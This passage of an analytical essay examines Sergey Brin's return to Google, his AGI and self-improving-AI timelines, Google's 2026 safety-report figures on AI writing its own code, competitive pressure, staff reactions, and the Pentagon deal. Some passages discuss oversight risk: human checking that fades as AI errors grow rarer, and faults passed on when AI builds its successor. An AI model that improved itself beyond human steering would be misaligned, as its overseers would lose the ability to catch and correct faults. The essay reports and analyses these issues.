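The admission was useful because improving an AI is mostly work on computers, and a system could become very good at it while being unable to do physical work such as fixing a tap. Brin may believe that self-improvement would soon lead to everything else, but he did not make that argument at AGI House, and the need for robots and physical experiments might delay the rest for years.

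He also guessed that something close to the transformer could be enough for AGI, since that design already worked for images and video. Earlier in the talk, an audience member had suggested that a superintelligence could solve a class of problems with no known fast and reliable method, such as finding the shortest route through many cities. Brin disagreed, saying that most computer scientists suspect no such method exists and that, if they are right, greater intelligence would not help. He thought people used "superintelligence" simply to mean AI smarter than humans.

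When someone asked what comes after AGI, Brin had no answer. He said everyone was focused on speeding up AI, listed the web and mobile phones as earlier waves, and told the questioner that anyone who knew would "have a fantastic company". He treated it as a question about the next industry. One might expect someone who thinks AI will start improving itself within a few years to have thought more about what it would do next.

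### How far self-improvement has got

Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that October. One heading reads "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and another states that AI is automating some parts of the research while humans remain involved. Yet in an interview published by the Financial Times on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu credited recursive self-improvement with much of the lab's recent progress. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he considers it a major factor in both the models' abilities and the faster pace of releases.

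The two statements are about different things, although they sound contradictory. In October, Google was asking whether the whole process of producing better AI had sped up significantly. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI helping researchers to design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that he did not claim the process ran by itself. As the arithmetic of coding time shows, AI can do much of the work without making the whole job much faster. His remark also came six weeks and three models later, so the situation may have changed. Google also has some reason to sound calmer in a safety report than in a newspaper.

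According to figures The News International takes from the October report, AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. If the 91% and 88% figures cover the same changes, at least 79% of changes were mostly AI's work and still needed a human. That is close to what Brin predicted in 2025, when he wrote that self-improvement would begin with a lot of human help.

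None of these figures measures whether the resulting models are better. Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October 2026 and entered the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used ranking of AI models, in ninth place, according to FutureSearch. This was a poor start for the model that Pichai had said Google needed. Google released three more Gemini 4 models by 18 November, and Argon's ranking does not show how good they are. Four releases in five weeks is quick, but faster releases do not necessarily mean faster improvement, especially when the models are variants of one family.

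Whether Brin's "before 2030" timeline is on course depends on what he meant by AGI. He probably meant AI that improves itself, since he had tied AGI to takeoff in the memo three months earlier. If AI only has to help build better AI, Google had reached that point by late 2026. But that is a very low standard, because AutoML, which Brin mentioned in his 2018 letter, was already designing neural networks. If AI has to improve itself without people steering it, and fast enough to count as takeoff, Google's October findings show that the company had not yet reached that point, with a little over three years left.

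The definition Brin called more correct requires AI to do anything a person can do, including physical work. He has given no separate date for AI meeting that standard. In November, Kavukcuoglu described AGI as the lab's long-term goal and said its exact definition was still unsettled.

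## Brin's reasons, competitive pressure and how others read the change

Brin explained his return to Google at least six times between August 2023 and December 2025, and his main reason hardly changed. He said AI was the most exciting thing he had seen in computer science, and he wanted to be part of it. He seldom cited rivals as a reason, but he wrote about beating or catching up with them in both his memos to staff.

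### What Brin says brought him back

When someone at the August 2023 hackathon asked Brin why he had returned, he said he had never known such a revolutionary time in computing and "didn't want to miss out", according to Heath. In *Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)*, the transcript of his March 2024 session, he says he came out of retirement "just because of the trajectory of AI". He says he no longer works on hardware, as he did at Google X, because it was harder in every way, AI was "the rocket ship", and he hoped a later AI would design a robot for him. In September 2024, he again said he didn't want to miss out, this time at the All-In Summit.

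In May 2025, Brin also told the hosts of the All-In podcast in Miami about meeting an OpenAI employee named Dan at a small party, according to The Singju Post's transcript. Dan asked what Brin was doing with himself and told him this was the "greatest transformative moment in computer science ever". Brin had already started going into the office a little, and he decided Dan was right.

He called the work "some of the most fun I've had in my life". He liked having no real executive duties and the freedom to look into any part of the system. He had spent a long time close to pre-training, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data, then moved on to post-training, which shapes how the trained model behaves. At Google's developer conference the same month, he told Kantrowitz that "anybody who's a computer scientist should not be retired right now".

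Brin gave his most personal account of returning to work in a December 2025 talk at Stanford's engineering school, published as Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025). He had planned to sit in cafés and study physics, but the pandemic closed the cafés about a month after he retired. He felt himself "spiraling" and "not being sharp", and he called retiring "the worst decision". Boredom would explain why he wanted to work again, and excitement about AI why he chose to work on it, but neither quite explains his hurry.

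At Stanford he also acknowledged Google's mistakes. He said Google had "underinvested" after publishing the transformer paper about eight years earlier, and had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things. OpenAI "ran with it", which he called a super smart insight. He said "we" throughout, fairly, since he was Alphabet's president when the paper came out and for more than two years afterwards. In his 2018 letter he had told shareholders that AI was the most significant development in computing in his lifetime, but by his later account Google was not taking one of its own best AI inventions seriously enough at the time.

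Later in the talk, a student asked how young entrepreneurs could avoid repeating old mistakes. Brin gave the example of Google Glass, the company's early smart glasses, which he said he had tried to sell before they were cheap or polished enough. So he regretted releasing the glasses too early and a chatbot too late. These regrets are compatible, since a chatbot is much easier to improve after release than a pair of glasses. Both concern commercial failure rather than harm to anyone.

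### What he said about risk in Miami and at Stanford

Brin did not mention the 2018 letter at the All-In Summit, in Miami or at Stanford, and he did not say that his view of AI's risks had changed. He was asked questions similar to those he had raised in the letter.

Jonathan Levin, Stanford's president, asked whether people were ready for how fast AI was advancing. Brin replied that people were getting great use out of it, "even though there are doom and gloom forecasts here and there". He added that AI systems were "periodically dumb enough that you're always like supervising them anyway".

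This is the closest he came in the three talks to answering his old question about whether AI was safe. It's a reasonable description of how people used chatbots in 2025, but it makes safety depend on AI continuing to make obvious mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, people will check less often, and the mistakes that remain will be harder to spot. The argument is weakest for AI that improves itself, and ten months earlier Brin had told Google's researchers to aim for that kind of AI.

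In Miami, an interviewer brought up an old remark attributed to Larry Page, that humans were a stepping stone in evolution. Brin joked that "nerdy guys" sometimes drink too much wine. He then said that AI was already better than he was at some maths and coding, and that this didn't bother him because he used it as a tool. He said he might see it differently if AI became even more capable, but did not say what sort of capability would change his mind.

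He also told the Miami audience that he had asked an AI tool to read one of the Gemini team's work chats and say who deserved a promotion. It picked a quiet engineer he had barely noticed. Her manager agreed that she had been working very hard, and Brin thought the promotion had gone through. In 2018 he had asked whether such tools were fair and whether people could understand what they were doing. Brin was sensible to check with the manager, but he told the story as a success even though he could say only that the AI had detected "something".

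He told the Stanford students that AI would certainly change careers but that nobody could say how. He advised them not to switch from computer science to comparative literature, because AI was probably even better at that.

### The case for competition

Brin's bursts of activity came after rivals' successes. The Wall Street Journal's sources said he attended AI meetings from late 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Cai writes that his April 2026 appeal to staff came as Anthropic raced ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model, and compares it to his efforts after ChatGPT. Heath wrote in 2023 that "everything changed" for the founders when Google had to respond to ChatGPT. In *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was ‘spiraling’ before returning to work*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) suggested that Brin's efforts may have been necessary because OpenAI had caught Google off guard.

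Brin's regret about chatbots also depends on competition. Google's caution looks like a mistake largely because OpenAI released a chatbot first and people loved it. Before ChatGPT, holding back a flawed chatbot seemed to do Google little harm. Afterwards, the company could lose users, researchers and perhaps part of its search business by waiting. That pressure could have led Brin to accept more risk and call for speed in 2025, after calling for care in 2018, even if he hadn't changed his mind about how dangerous AI is.

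However, the timing does not prove that Brin returned because of competition. ChatGPT was a rival's success, but it was also the most striking demonstration yet of what language models could do, so either fear of losing or a computer scientist's excitement about the technology would explain why he came back that winter.

His shareholding doesn't establish his reasons either. It gives him a fortune to protect, but it also lets him work on whatever he likes at Google, and he held the shares throughout his retirement. At the All-In Summit, an interviewer mentioned his super-voting stock and asked whether he was comfortable with Google embarrassing itself. He replied that his view did not particularly rest on his stock (*In conversation with Sergey Brin*), but he would say that whether or not it was true.

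Brin said at Stanford that Google's offices were closed when he first wanted to go back, and that after "a number of months" some people returned and he began joining them occasionally. That would put his first visits well before ChatGPT. The Journal reported that he was already in AI meetings in late 2022, which is hard to reconcile with Lichtenberg's dating of the reopening to 2023. Most likely he came back because he was restless, and ChatGPT helped turn his occasional visits into something like regular work.

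Gemini 3 briefly put Google ahead of its competitors in November 2025, and Brin was still at work a few weeks later. At Stanford he told students not to bother with the public version of Gemini's voice mode yet, because he was using a much better one while driving and needed a few weeks to release it. That fits enthusiasm better than fear, but the lead was too short to show much about how he acts when Google is winning.

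Competition is a poor explanation for Brin's interest in coding. He put coding first in the February 2025 memo because he thought it would lead to self-improving AI. A DeepMind engineer quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) said that Google failed to prioritize coding that summer because it was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. If so, competition at first drew Google away from what Brin wanted, and pushed it towards coding only later, when Anthropic's lead there became painful. The episode suggests that a founder's memo was not enough to redirect the lab in 2025.

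VentureBeat's *At Google I/O, Sergey Brin makes surprise appearance* described him as more interested in competitive positioning than in scientific precision. But the next remark it quotes, about computer scientists and retirement, has nothing to do with Google's rivals, and he had just told Kantrowitz that the race was not why he came back. His excitement is probably genuine and probably explains why he spends his days on Gemini, but competition better explains the urgency he demands of everyone else.

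### How colleagues and reporters see him

Hassabis gave the warmest account in February 2026, while he still ran Google DeepMind, telling Fortune that having Brin programming alongside the teams had "been fantastic". According to Lichtenberg, the founders' return helped advance the technology and secure the resources for training large models. Hassabis wanted to bring back the "shipping culture" of Google's earlier years, taking calculated risks and releasing products quickly, while staying rigorous about what the company put out.

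Hassabis's praise has some support. Brin said in Miami that he had found an internal web page listing Gemini among the tools Google's engineers were not allowed to use for coding. He fought the rule, complained to his boss and got it changed, though he said it took a shocking amount of time. A junior engineer might never have managed it. Still, Brin and Page together control most of Alphabet's votes, so Hassabis could hardly have told a reporter that Brin was hindering the work.

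Brin was more modest about his role, according to CEOInterviews.AI. He told the June 2026 audience at AGI House that people had "a little bit exaggerated" how much his presence helped Gemini. He credited the team's momentum and asked, "who wouldn't want to be pushing the edges of intelligence?" According to the site's summary of the talk, he described himself as a "rabble rouser" who pushes Kavukcuoglu and the Gemini team.

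One engineer on the staff told Nolan that Brin was "incredibly hands-on", in contrast to Hassabis, whom the engineer had never seen walking around the Gemini area. (Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California.) The engineer, who had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time, also said that telling people to do so constantly "usually doesn't work that well, and people do burn out".

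The engineer did not blame Brin by name, but Brin used the same 60-hour figure in his memo and warned of burnout only among people who worked much longer. An engineer with a deadline may well burn out at fewer hours than a founder like Brin, who can choose his projects and greatly enjoys them. Google responded that AI is an intensely competitive field and that some of its researchers had publicly said they were excited about their work.

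Heath was more critical of the 2025 memo in The Verge. Some employees had told him it was ironic for Brin to recommend 12-hour days after he and Page had arguably left Google "rudderless" in 2019, just before the AI boom. Brin has since more or less conceded the point about leaving. The employees' complaint is a fair one about his standing to lecture people who stayed, but it doesn't show his advice was wrong.

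Heath also thought it telling that Brin, who had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a month earlier, seemed to be using his power to remove Gemini's guardrails. Heath implies that politics played a part, and he may be right, but Brin had already complained about Gemini's left-leaning answers in March 2024, long before the inauguration.

How worrying the memo is depends on which guardrails Brin meant, since some of a chatbot's filters guard against severe harm. But much of that protection lies outside the chatbot. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release, monitor what AI agents do inside the company, and check how much AI is speeding up AI research, as Google did in its October 2026 safety report.

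Google could drop most of the filters that irritate ordinary users and keep all of these safeguards. Brin's complaint about "nanny products" therefore seems to be mainly about product quality. His remark about takeoff matters more for severe harm, because an AI that helps build its successor could pass on a fault that no chatbot filter would catch. Heath singled out the filters and did not comment on takeoff.

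By August 2026 the press was describing Brin as having prevailed over DeepMind's research culture. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*, a summary of a Financial Times report sourced to a dozen people familiar with Google, described the reshuffle as cementing Brin's influence and noted that Kavukcuoglu now led Gemini's development from a desk beside Brin. Cai reported that some of the departing leaders' teams had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and that staff feared commercial interests would now take over. If the staff are right, the push for self-improving AI has gained ground inside Google while a group with broader scientific aims has lost influence.

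Hassabis gave a different account in his note to staff, published in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He wrote that he had decided the time was right to hand over daily operations so that he could "focus on the big picture". Two of Cai's sources said he had begun handing Gemini's management to deputies soon after the project started in 2023, which is consistent with his account, although departing bosses usually write something similar.

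Others also had reasons to want the change. Leaders of Google's cloud business hoped that Kavukcuoglu would ease their disputes with DeepMind over scarce AI chips, and Google had been gradually reducing the lab's independence since buying it in 2014. Brin was probably one of several people pushing for the change. The position of his desk shows that Kavukcuoglu listens to him, but not that he makes the decisions.

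### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon deal

In February 2025, the month of Brin's memo, Google removed from its AI Principles the 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

According to Nolan, more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider because they were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the lab's AI safety team, resigned over the deal in June after arguing against it internally for months. A group of London staff began a union drive in May, which Nolan traces to the change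 in the principles.

Competitive pressure is also evident here, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Google could have refused too, but it had reason to expect serious consequences.

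Nolan reports both decisions without describing any role for Brin. The employees addressed their letter to Pichai, and Turner tried to win over Jeff Dean. Brin may well approve of the deal, since he defended Google's work for the Pentagon in 2018, but that doesn't mean he made the decision. As a board member with a large share of the votes, he could have objected, and he bears some responsibility for what the company does. The same is true of Page, but Google's contracts are not reliable evidence of either man's views on weapons.
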